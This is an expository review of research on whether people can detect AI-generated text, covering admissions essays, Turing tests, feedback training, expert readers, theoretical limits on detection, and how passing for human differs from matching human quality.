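People who read one kind of text for a living might notice more. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested five admissions officers at an American master's programme in public policy. Four officers rated 100 essays and one rated 60 of them, on a scale from 1, "very likely human", to 6, "very likely AI". Real applicants had submitted the essays in 2023 or 2024 in answer to the same question. GPTZero, a commercial detector, had classified half of the 100 essays as AI-written and half as human. The researchers matched the two halves on the applicants' backgrounds so that officers could not use a weak academic record, for instance, to tell them apart.

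Their ratings had an AUC of 0.70 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.75). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI essay gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, 0.70 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74, or 64% accuracy for a rater who favours neither answer. This is somewhat better than the crowdworkers did on GPT-2's stories.

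Most of the officers gave the AI essays higher ratings on average, but one gave nearly every essay a 2, perhaps because they couldn't tell the essays apart or didn't want to accuse anyone. Those ratings lower the pooled AUC, so some of the other officers probably had an AUC above 0.70. With only five participants, though, the study provides little evidence about admissions officers in general.

Nobody knows who wrote these essays, or with which model. GPTZero rarely mistakes human writing for AI text, and it flagged only 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT. But it may have missed some AI essays, and an officer who correctly identified one of those would be marked wrong. It may also flag mainly the essays with the most obvious machine style, which would overstate the officers' accuracy.

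Officers gave lower marks to essays they more strongly suspected were AI-written. For each step up the AI scale, they rated an essay's quality about 0.11 points lower on a six-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for an automated quality score, GPTZero's verdict and the applicant's background. GPTZero's verdict made no measurable difference to the marks.

Subject knowledge did not help the readers in *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had or were working toward a doctorate, to read abstracts of machine-learning papers. Each abstract was the original, a version Llama 3.1 8B had edited, or a version the model had written from the full paper. The originals all dated from before ChatGPT, so we can be fairly sure that people wrote them.

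In the group that had to guess, 33 readers made 98 judgments and got 35 right (36%), while random guessing among three options would give 33%. They recognised only 3 of the 33 fully generated abstracts and called 20 of them human-written. They called a smaller share of the originals human-written (14 of 32), although the gap could be chance. Llama 3.1 8B, which generated the abstracts, is small enough to run on ordinary hardware, so even a model that isn't a leading system can write an abstract that specialists accept.

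### Live conversation

In a two-party Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with one hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In the three-party version, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick out the person. A machine that passes half the time in the three-party version was picked as often as the person, but in the two-party version judges may still have called real people human more often than they did the machine.

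Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, reported that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt. Judges took real people for human in 66% of games, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent, even though the GPT-4 rate was close to 50%. The two rates give a d′ of about 0.42. Judges recognised the control systems much more easily. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22% of games and GPT-3.5 in 20%, which gives a d′ of about 1.2 for each.

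*Who are you?* (2026) describes a far larger two-party game, in which more than 1.5 million players each spent two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. They were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when their partner was a bot, so they must have been right more than 68% of the time when it was human. They too therefore had some ability to tell the two apart, but leaned toward answering "human".

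*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026, first released in 2025) found that judges picked each of three systems as the human at least half the time. The best-known result is for GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person. *Who are you?* reports that judges chose it as the human in 73% of games.

If the judges had noticed no difference, they would have picked GPT-4.5 in about half of the games. Nor can a general leaning toward "human" explain the excess, because each judge had to call one partner human and the other a machine. Something in the conversations must have steered the judges toward GPT-4.5 fairly consistently. They perceived a difference between the person and the machine and drew the wrong conclusion from it. They were right in 27% of games, which for a side-by-side choice gives

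d′ = √2 × z(0.27) ≈ −0.87.

GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test by the usual standard, since judges did no better than chance at telling it from a person. But its messages showed more of the traits judges expect from people than the people's own messages did, so the two were not interchangeable.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026) point out in *Cultural Competence in Context* that the models passed only with elaborate prompts written by the researchers, and only in English with American participants. In May 2026 they ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail because Finnish is scarce in training data and the spoken language differs a good deal from the written one. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than designing a character themselves. Each judge put at least three questions to a person and the model, saw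 both answers side by side, and chose which one they thought was human after every round and again at the end.

The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model passed by the researchers' criterion because this result did not differ significantly from chance. A small sample makes that criterion easy to meet. Excluding the undecided games, 17 out of 33 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 35% and 67%, so the judges may have had a modest ability to tell the model from the human that the test did not detect. The model also received the length of the human's answer and had to match it, which removed a clue that might have helped or misled the judges.

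Group conversation doesn't remove the problem either. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged whether the others were human or machine. The people took some of the models for human.

### Mistaken clues

*Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) studied the rules of thumb behind such mistakes. Participants judged self-presentations, in which people introduce themselves. Across six experiments with 4,600 people, accuracy was 50–52%, according to Dibia (2026) in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. One flawed rule, noted by Akpinar and colleagues, was that personal pronouns are a sign of a human author, when language models readily write "I" and "my" too.

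Readers who treat personal pronouns as a sign of human writing will have 50% accuracy if people and machines use them equally often, and lower accuracy if machines use them more. A persona prompt can turn a useless clue into a misleading one by telling the model to do things readers associate with people.

In the Finnish test, judges mentioned colloquial language in 23 rounds and took it as a sign of the human every time. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. ChatGPT had proposed its own prompt, which included instructions to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences and to avoid writing too formally or too perfectly. Judging people by their language was reasonable, since it had been the most reliable way to expose players in earlier imitation games, where people posed as members of a group they didn't belong to.

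Segersven and Henttonen scored each kind of clue from −1 (every verdict wrong) to 1 (every verdict right). Clues from language scored −0.35. Clues from personal memories, feelings and tastes scored 0.14, and questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29, though that last score is based on only 24 rounds and might be due to chance. The average over all 178 rounds was −0.02. Judges who notice real differences can therefore still perform at chance level if they interpret some of them correctly and others backwards.

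The machine-learning readers made similar mistakes with research abstracts. Three of them attributed human-written abstracts to a model, one because the results were missing, another because of "unnecessarily complicated phrases", and a third because of poor academic writing. One reader thought a generated abstract was the work of "a well educated researcher". These readers seem to have treated bad writing as a sign of machine text. They were moderately confident in their answers for both human and generated abstracts.

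Readers raise the same suspicion unprompted. Dibia found that 4.4% of 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers accused the book of being AI-generated. Among reviews of books about generative AI, 13 of 37 did. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as little more than an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Others pointed to more concrete evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. It is unknown which books a model wrote, so the accusations can't be checked. But readers can spot the concrete evidence without judging style, and laboratory experiments usually leave such evidence out.

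### Length, genre, prompt and model

The main experiments differ in several respects at once.

| Study | Text | Model | How the researchers prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Humans Tell?* | News fragments | Six, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o | With personas | No measurable difference |
| Isley and colleagues | Essays of 250–500 words | Unknown | Applicants wrote the prompts, if any | AUC 0.70 |
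| Akpinar and colleagues | Abstracts, with 150–200 words requested | Llama 3.1 8B | With a publisher's guidelines for abstracts | 36% right, 33% by chance |
| Jones and Bergen | Short conversations in English | GPT-4.5 | With a persona | 27% right |
| Segersven and Henttonen | Conversations in Finnish | ChatGPT 5.2 | With a persona the model wrote | 17 right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |

Comparisons within a single study are more informative about the effect of the model. In the news study, readers did not respond differently to models of very different strength, but with the short answers that Zhao and colleagues collected, readers found GPT-5 much harder to recognise than GPT-4. A fragment of news may contain too little evidence for readers to recognise even a weaker model's text, in which case a stronger model cannot make the task harder.

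The prompt can matter more than the model. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test only when prompted to adopt a persona, and GPT-4's 49.7% in 2023 was the result for its best prompt only. A model's results therefore depend on how much effort went into disguising it. This also makes Turing tests a limited guide to ordinary chatbot answers, since nobody tells a chatbot to hide what it is when raters compare its answers for quality.

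Longer texts are not clearly easier for readers to identify as machine-written. The oral surgery reviewers read whole manuscripts and were right 54% of the time, while the admissions officers did better with much shorter essays. But a sample of twenty reviewers is too small to rule out a moderate effect of length, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

Genre alone doesn't explain the results either. In Ramos's review, three studies used personal statements for medical or health training. Eight spine surgeons could not tell which ones a model had written, 17 medical school readers were right 56% of the time, and the two physical therapy assessors were almost never wrong. The generated statements may have been cruder in the last study, or the assessors may have known what to look for. Dibia mentions evidence for the second explanation. People who use language models for writing every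 day can recognise generated non-fiction with high accuracy.

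## Whether training or experience restores detection

Raters who did no better than chance with GPT-3 often expected machines to write badly, so they looked for the wrong things. Clark and colleagues ran a second study to test whether a short lesson would help. They gave 1,170 new Mechanical Turk workers one of three lessons, then had each worker judge five of the human and GPT-3 texts from the first study.

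The simplest training was a longer set of instructions that recommended checking for repetition and factual errors and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Another group practiced on three passages, and after each one saw the right answer and a short explanation of what hinted at the text's source. The remaining workers saw the same three passages, each paired with one from the other source that began with the same prompt, and had to pick out the machine-generated one.

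| Lesson | Pay | Accuracy | "Human" answers, by genre | "Definitely" answers, by genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first study) | $1.25 | 50% | 62–66% | 48–52% |
| Instructions | $1.25 | 52% | 58–68% | 46–52% |
| Worked examples | $1.75 | 55% | 54–58% | 64–66% |
| Paired examples | $2.25 | 53% | 48–54% | 50–57% |

Only the worked examples produced a statistically significant improvement over no training, and only when the three genres were pooled. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on stories, 6.2 on recipes and 1.9 on news. Calculated as for the untrained workers, d′ rose from −0.10 to 0.34 on stories and from 0.01 to 0.32 on recipes, but stayed at about 0.15 on news. Even on stories, workers with three examples did worse against GPT-3 than untrained workers had done against GPT-2.

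The examples changed what workers paid attention to much more than how well they detected machine-written text. In samples of 150 comments, the share of reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%, while reasons about form fell from 47% to 33% and beliefs about what machines can write fell from 28% to 18%. Workers also became more willing to call a text machine-written. But agreement between them (Krippendorff's alpha) never exceeded 0.11, and the group that reached 0.11 was right only 50% of the time. Looking at content probably didn't help much in such short passages.

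The worked examples also raised confidence more than accuracy. "Definitely" answers rose by about 14 points and accuracy by 5. Clark and colleagues still recommend examples for anyone who has to run small evaluations on Mechanical Turk, because they give raters a more realistic idea of what machines can write. A more demanding lesson, in which workers rewrote generated text to make it more human, failed because most workers dropped out.

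### Practice with feedback

In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) gave students at the University of Pennsylvania much more practice than three examples by having them play a detection game. Each round began with a sentence written by a person and revealed up to nine more, one at a time. The player had to say when a language model, usually GPT-2 XL, took over. The game then showed whether a person or the model had written each sentence. Players earned five points for picking the first generated sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they were late, and none for guessing too early.

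Over 21,646 judgments, players found the exact sentence where the machine text began 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They averaged 2.08 points a round, compared with 1.31 for guessing. To check effort, some rounds switched to an unrelated news article instead of machine text. Players averaged only 2.75 points on those, so some of their misses in other rounds were probably due to inattention or the game's format rather than the quality of GPT-2's writing.

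The players came from two sections of a course on artificial intelligence. Students in one section earned the same extra credit whatever they scored, and they did not improve with practice (the correlation between rounds played and score was −0.06). Students in the other section earned credit in proportion to their points and received a guide to the errors language models make, with annotated examples, and their scores improved with practice (a correlation of 0.42).

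Both sections saw the right answer after every round, so feedback alone was not enough. The study can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the incentive, because the same students had both. In the exit survey, having read the guide predicted a player's score better than any other answer, but students who read the guide may also have concentrated more.

Players averaged about 2.5 points when they stopped because a sentence defied common sense, was irrelevant or contradicted an earlier one, but only 1.8 when they stopped because of bad grammar. Recipes were the easiest genre, although they had been the hardest for the crowdworkers judging GPT-2 text. The students could check each step against the ingredient list and notice, for example, a step that adds cream when the list has none.

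A later round of the game added GPT-3, and scores on its text did not differ significantly from scores on GPT-2 XL's. Dugan and colleagues attribute this mostly to the sentence-by-sentence format, which gives players less context and needs far more data to separate strong models. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that practice would work as well on GPT-3.

The effect of feedback is clearer in a later experiment with GPT-4o. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) had 254 native Czech speakers each judge 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. For each pair, the researchers had GPT-4o continue the opening of a real Czech text in the same style, then set part of that continuation beside part of the real one. A random half of the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right, and the other half learned their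 results only at the end.

| | Feedback after each pair | No feedback until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| 95% interval | 62.4–67.8% | 52.0–58.7% |
| d′ (side by side) | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Change in odds of a correct answer per trial | +5% | No significant change |

A gain of 5% per trial multiplies the odds by about 2.7 over 20 trials. Someone who averaged 65% would start at around 53% and finish at around 75%. The actual curve is too noisy to confirm those endpoints, but the feedback group was consistently ahead in the second half of the experiment.

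The two groups were equally confident on average. Participants without feedback were least accurate when they were most certain, and at the top of the confidence scale they were right less than half the time. Participants with feedback were usually right when they were very sure. Across the whole scale, though, the link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group was not statistically significant, so feedback did more to remove false confidence than to make confidence a reliable guide to accuracy.

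Several participants without feedback were wrong on most pairs. Like the judges in the Finnish Turing test, they had presumably mistaken some signs of human writing for signs of machine writing, or the reverse. One common mistake was to assume that the easier text to read was the human one. Participants without feedback had nearly eight times the odds of being right when the human text was also the one they found more readable, compared with 3.4 times for those with feedback. Finding out that they were wrong was enough to make many participants change strategy, without anyone explaining the clues to them.

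How often participants used AI made no measurable difference in either group. But in the group without feedback, participants who agreed more strongly that AI writes grammatically correct text did better.

GPT-4o's text may have been easier to detect here than in ordinary use. The researchers asked for continuations of at least 5,000 words. They also set the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most likely token at every step and can cause it to repeat itself. In the published example, a mushroom expert says that he loves mushrooms, then that he loves their smell, shape and colours, and continues like this for several sentences.

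### Readers who write with language models

The best human results come from untrained people. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Readers labelled each article as human-written or machine-generated, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision, but they never found out which answers were right.

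Five people read the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the machine articles. Four never used language models for writing. They caught 56.7% of the machine articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. Their average confidence was nevertheless 4.03 out of 5. The fifth reader edited AI-generated text every day and was almost always right.

To find more people like the fifth reader, the researchers recruited ten freelancers with a background in writing or editing who often used language models. They tested them on five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong, and five freelancers got at least four right. Those five then read the rest of the batch, and four scored at least 90%. These four and the fifth reader became the study's experts.

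The experts were not a typical sample of people who write with ChatGPT. Half of the frequent users failed the first test, although it was hard. Scores on the first batch are high partly because the researchers used it to choose the experts, so the other four batches are a fairer test. The table shows the percentage of machine articles that each expert detected.

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to evade | Human articles wrongly flagged, all batches |
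|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

The majority vote of the five experts was wrong about one of the 300 articles, which was written by o1-pro, a version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. For the last batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it. The experts became less confident, but four of the five still caught at least 87% of the articles.

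The paper gives two different sets of false-alarm rates for the first batch. Its summary table has 51.7% for the non-experts and 4.0% for the experts, while the text has 52.5% and 3.3%. The experts' individual scores average 3.3%, which matches the text. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

A detection skill learned from one model may fail on the next. Expert 3 caught 28 of the 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles, then 5 of 30 by o1-pro and none of those written to evade detection. This reader had come to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them often. The experts got no feedback, so Expert 3 had no way of finding out that these cues were misleading. Expert 2 relied heavily on a list of words that ChatGPT overuses and did worse on Claude, wrongly flagging 30% of the human articles in that batch as AI-generated.

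Voting hid these failures because the experts relied on different clues. One noticed that the models kept naming people Emily or Sarah (at least one of those names appears in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of Claude's). Others looked at lists of three, the flow of the argument, or whether quotations sounded like speech. If Expert 3 were always wrong on the evasive articles, Expert 4 were always right, and the other three made independent mistakes at the rates in the table, the majority would still be right about 97% of the time. Pooling judgments had helped little with the fake Amazon reviews of 2019 because most of those judges shared a bias toward answering "human".

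The non-experts noticed some of the same features but misread them. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words models overuse. They also thought correct grammar pointed to a human author, although the human-written articles had more grammatical mistakes.

Five readers are too few to show how common this ability is, and all the human articles were professionally edited journalism. The method is also slow, at 8 to 12 articles an hour, and expensive, at about $865 per person for the five batches.

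### The best that any detector can do

Training can only teach a reader to use differences that exist. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) sets out how accurate a perfect detector could be. Let P_H(x) and P_A(x) be the probabilities that a human source and a machine source, respectively, produce a particular text x. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to choose the source more likely to produce x. That rule is wrong whenever the less likely source produced the text, so each text adds ½ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)} to the error rate.

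Added up over all texts, the minimums give the overlap between the two distributions. The total variation distance is the part that does not overlap:

TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)| = 1 − Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)}.

The lowest possible error is therefore ½(1 − TV), and

best accuracy = ½ + TV/2.

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and generated text is 0 when they are identical, and nobody can then do better than a coin toss. If no text could come from both sources, TV is 1 and a perfect detector never errs. In an invented example, texts come in three kinds, and only a text's kind helps identify its source.

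| Kind of text | Share of human texts | Share of machine texts | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulaic | 10% | 45% | Machine |
| Plain | 50% | 50% | Either |
| Quirky | 40% | 5% | Human |

The overlap is 10% + 50% + 5% = 65%, so TV is 0.35 and the best possible accuracy is 67.5%. A reader who sees no difference between the three kinds will score 50%. A reader who notices the differences but attributes quirks to machines and formulas to people will score 32.5%. Feedback could raise either reader's accuracy to 67.5%, but practice could not raise it further without more text or other evidence.

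The formula also implies that if any detector reaches an accuracy of a on equal numbers of human and machine texts, TV must be at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. On Russell's first batch, the non-experts' accuracy of about 52% would imply only that TV is at least about 0.05. But four detection programs, Pangram, GPTZero, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, made no mistakes on the same 60 articles, so the articles contained evidence that the non-experts missed. On the 240 articles in the later batches, the experts' majority vote made one mistake, which puts TV at about 0.95 or higher even after allowing for sampling error.

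Readers can sometimes distinguish generated text from human writing even when an automated detector mostly fails to. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short literary excerpts by trained writers with excerpts by language models, all imitating well-known authors. The detector Pangram caught 97% of the generated excerpts when the models had only been given instructions and examples, but 3% when the researchers had fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works. General readers then saw a human excerpt and a fine-tuned model's excerpt side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose the model's as closer to the author's style about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two sources had been identical. The readers weren't asked which excerpt was generated, but they in effect separated the two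 sources better than Pangram did.

Schnell also points out that neither human nor machine writing has a single distribution. Both vary with genre, author, model and prompt, so the TV for American magazine articles and GPT-4o is a poor guide to the TV for student essays or another model. Expert 3 had this difficulty with o1-pro.

The formula assumes that half the texts are machine-generated, as in most experiments. If only 10 of 1,000 articles were machine-generated, a reader with the experts' average rates from the first batch would catch about 9 of them but also flag about 33 of the 990 human-written articles. Most of the flagged articles would be human-written, even though the reader is just as good at telling the sources apart.

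### Models from 2026

The newest model tested on these trained or experienced readers was o1-pro, from 2024. No comparable test seems to exist for models from 2026, so it isn't known whether such readers can still recognise machine text as reliably.

Software can still tell machine-generated text from human writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked leading language models to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of about 36,000 documents, without tools or reference texts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-generated documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents. The newest version of the detector Pangram also caught 97% and flagged no human documents. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. Many of the documents were already public, so the models might have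 seen them in training. However, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories that people published or models generated after the detectors' training data ended.

General language models have not always been able to identify who wrote a text. On a smaller sample that included texts of mixed origin, GPT-4o was right about who wrote the prose only 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both models read the same documents, so the newer one must have used evidence that GPT-4o missed. Mixed texts remain harder, though. When a person had the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose, Fable 5.2 identified the prose as AI-written 81% of the time. Some of those edits changed only about 2% of the words, so it is debatable whether the result should count as AI-written.

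These results show that 2026 text still carries evidence of its origin, but not that people could learn to see it. A program may rely on word frequencies, as the classifiers did with GPT-2. Still, people seem able to follow some of the evidence. Desai and colleagues asked the models to explain their verdicts with quotations, and the explanations matched traits of AI writing that earlier research had described. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) describes a detector that gives specific evidence for each verdict, and suggests that readers could use it to get better at detection themselves. That would be a much longer version of Clark's worked examples, and readers might also learn the detector's mistakes.

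### From spotting origin to judging quality

Someone who can recognise machine text may still be a poor judge of which text is better. With GPT-2 the two skills overlapped heavily, because the most reliable clues in the students' game were also faults in the writing, such as a recipe that contradicted itself.

By 2024, fewer of the clues to a text's origin were also clues to its quality. Quoting someone called Emily, or writing "notes" and "explains" where a journalist would write "says", can suggest that an article was generated but doesn't make it worse. Grammatical mistakes had even come to suggest a human author, so a reader who had learned to judge origin by them would have to ignore that lesson when judging quality. Russell's experts also used clues that do affect quality, such as dull phrasing, irrelevant detail and empty conclusions. They mentioned originality in 24% of their explanations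 and clarity in 20%, but vocabulary in 53%.

The Czech experiment offers some evidence that judging how well a text reads and detecting who wrote it become more separate skills as people learn. Participants said which text was easier to read before they judged who wrote it. Feedback weakened the connection between the two answers because participants learned to rely less on how well a text read.

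Chakrabarty and colleagues come closest to testing the link from the other direction. When the models had only been prompted, the study's 28 expert readers, who had trained as writers in master's programmes, chose the machine excerpt for quality about 27% of the time. The higher Pangram's score for an excerpt, the less these readers liked it. But Pangram flagged nearly every prompted machine excerpt and no human ones, so its score nearly matched authorship, and the correlation largely restates the readers' preference for human writing. A more useful finding is that stylistic features, chiefly the number of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the relationship, as clichés can both indicate machine writing and make readers dislike it.

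The 516 general readers did not penalise excerpts that Pangram could detect, and chose the prompted machine excerpts for quality about 57% of the time. After ChatGPT was trained on the author's books, the expert readers also chose its excerpts slightly more often than the human ones. None of these readers had to identify who wrote the excerpts, and Russell's experts did not have to choose the better article. A direct test would give the same readers both tasks and check whether those who are best at detecting machine text also find more factual errors or agree more closely with specialists.

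The ability to recognize AI-written text has little direct use in the comparisons that train language models, because a model usually wrote both outputs. But the habit of reading closely and the knowledge of where models tend to go wrong could carry over. An experienced rater who knows that fluent text can contain invented quotations has a reason to check them. However, a rater who has learned to dislike certain vocabulary may reject a correct answer that uses it in favor of an incorrect one, much as the admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written.

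## Passing for human writing versus matching its quality

A model's text is indistinguishable from a person's if readers can't tell them apart, and it reaches quality parity if it is as good as a person's. A text can meet either standard without meeting the other, and published experiments include examples of every combination. Reports on new models often treat the two as a single achievement.

| | Worse than human writing | As good or better |
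|---|---|---|
| Recognised as machine text | GPT-2 recipes that used ingredients missing from the list | Literary excerpts that a detector flagged and general readers preferred |
| Not recognised | A GPT-3 news article with false church history | Poems that readers often took for human work and rated higher |

In the recipes from the students' detection game, a step that adds cream when the ingredient list has none helps readers recognise machine-generated text, and it also spoils the recipe. Some books on Amazon seem to have the same problem. Dibia found self-published titles about generative AI in which several reviewers independently reported pasted chatbot replies. Across the sample, critical reviewers who suspected AI authorship complained more than other critical reviewers about shallow content (by 0.90 standard deviations) and poor presentation (by 0.78). Their suspicions may be wrong,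 and some disappointed readers use "AI-generated" as an insult. Half of the critical reviews of the most suspected book mentioned AI authorship, but the book still had 4.1 stars, so many other buyers either missed the signs or didn't mind.

In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers leaned toward the prompted models' literary excerpts, while trained writers mostly chose the human ones. Whether the excerpts match human quality therefore depends on whose judgment counts, and a claim of quality parity means little without a stated standard. Whether they pass for human writing is also debatable, because software recognised them as machine-generated but nobody asked the readers to identify them.

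Nearly everyone who read GPT-3's article about the Methodist church thought a person had written it, but the article got the history wrong. The poems come from an experiment by Porter and Machery, described below.

### Hidden errors and obvious origins

Readers trying to spot machine-written text mostly go by how it reads, but a false date reads the same as a true one, so finding the error requires checking it against something outside the text. An error makes an article wrong whoever wrote it, but it is only weak evidence of a machine author, because people make mistakes too. Suppose 10% of human articles and 15% of machine articles contain a wrong date. If half of all the articles are machine-written, an article with a wrong date has a 15/25, or 60%, chance of being one of them.

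Translation errors can go unnoticed in a similar way. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translate "nurses" into Czech with a feminine word, although people who share a men's record are men. Someone who checks only the grammar will accept the result, and so will a judge who makes the same mistake as the translator. Zouhar and colleagues point out that judging a translation expertly often takes the same skill as producing one.

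Clark and colleagues had a related worry that crowdworkers may focus on fluency. Fluency is the easiest aspect of a text to assess because it doesn't require careful reading, and small paid tasks reward speed. Earlier research they cite also found that people's separate ratings of grammar, coherence and other qualities are often correlated, so a fluent text may get credit for coherence it lacks. Clark and colleagues encourage researchers to consider testing how useful a text is for some purpose, instead of how human it seems.

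A correct answer can also immediately reveal its origin through features unrelated to its correctness. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared professional work by people and by models after removing the models' names from the files. But OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A financial report in which Grok names itself can still have every figure right, so someone choosing the better of two reports should count this as a minor flaw in presentation at most.

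Readers may find it difficult to judge quality separately from authorship. Dibia describes an experiment in which 565 people gave identical paintings lower ratings for beauty, novelty and meaning when the label said "AI-generated" instead of "human-created". In another, readers favoured news articles labelled as human-written over identical ones labelled as computer-written, even when the computer-written versions had scored higher on credibility without labels. Recognising that a machine wrote a text can lower its quality score when the quality hasn't changed, so researchers comparing quality have to hide who wrote each text.

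### Variety that single texts can't show

A model can also fall short of human writing in a way that no single text reveals. Suppose people answer a greeting in ten ways, each 10% of the time, and a chatbot uses only two of them, each half the time. People use both replies, so a rater who reads one reply at a time will find nothing wrong.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, proposed a measure that detects this. The best possible detector needs only the probability that people would write a text and the probability that the model would. The researchers take the second from the model itself and replace the first with crowdworkers' average rating of how typical the text is. They train a simple classifier to tell human from machine texts using these two numbers. Their score, HUSE, is twice the classifier's error rate,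 so it is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it never errs.

In the greeting example, the ratings can't distinguish the chatbot's replies from human ones because all ten replies are equally typical. The chatbot gives two of them a probability of 0.5 each and the rest zero. A classifier that answers "machine" for those two and "human" for the other eight will be right about all of the chatbot's replies and 80% of the human ones. Its error rate is 10%, which gives a HUSE of 0.2. With the ratings alone, the classifier would have to guess, and the score would be 1. The difference between the two scores measures the variety missing from the chatbot's replies.

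Hashimoto and colleagues found that lowering the temperature when generating summaries and casual conversation improved the quality of individual texts but reduced the variety among them. Human ratings alone would have shown only the improvement. Their method also requires the probability that the model assigns to each text, including those written by people, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide.

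### The 2018 dispute over machine translation

Machine translation researchers argued about quality parity in 2018, the year before GPT-2. They could settle part of the argument because Microsoft had published its data.

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations, a definition that a small or noisy study can meet even if the machine is worse. Their texts came from the 2017 news test of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Each set of translations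 received at least 1,827 scores.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's highest-scoring system | 69.0 |
| New human translation, made from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output that people had corrected | 67.3 |
| Best machine system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 |
| WMT's original human translation | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The crowd workers did notice some differences. They clearly preferred the new human translation to WMT's original one, and even the new translation's 1.2-point lead over the corrected Google output was significant across three pooled rounds of scoring. But the scores did not separate WMT's human translation from the best WMT system. By the same definition, that weaker system was also at parity with a human translation, though not a very good one, so a parity claim depends on which human translation the system is compared with.

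Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the crowd workers had missed differences. They showed Microsoft's translation and the new human one side by side to professional translators with at least three years' experience, who compared both isolated sentences and whole articles. Some saw the Chinese and said which translation expressed its meaning better (adequacy), while others saw only the translations and said which was better English (fluency).

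| Question | What translators saw | Decisive votes | Share for the human translation | Preference margin | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 189 | 46% | −0.04 | 9% |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 178 | 58% | 0.08 | 11% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 172 | 62% | 0.12 | 17% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 143 | 69% | 0.19 | 29% |

Even professional translators did not reliably see a difference in adequacy when they judged single sentences. They slightly favored the machine translation, by an amount that could easily be chance. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human translation. The tie rates are calculated from the published vote counts and percentages.

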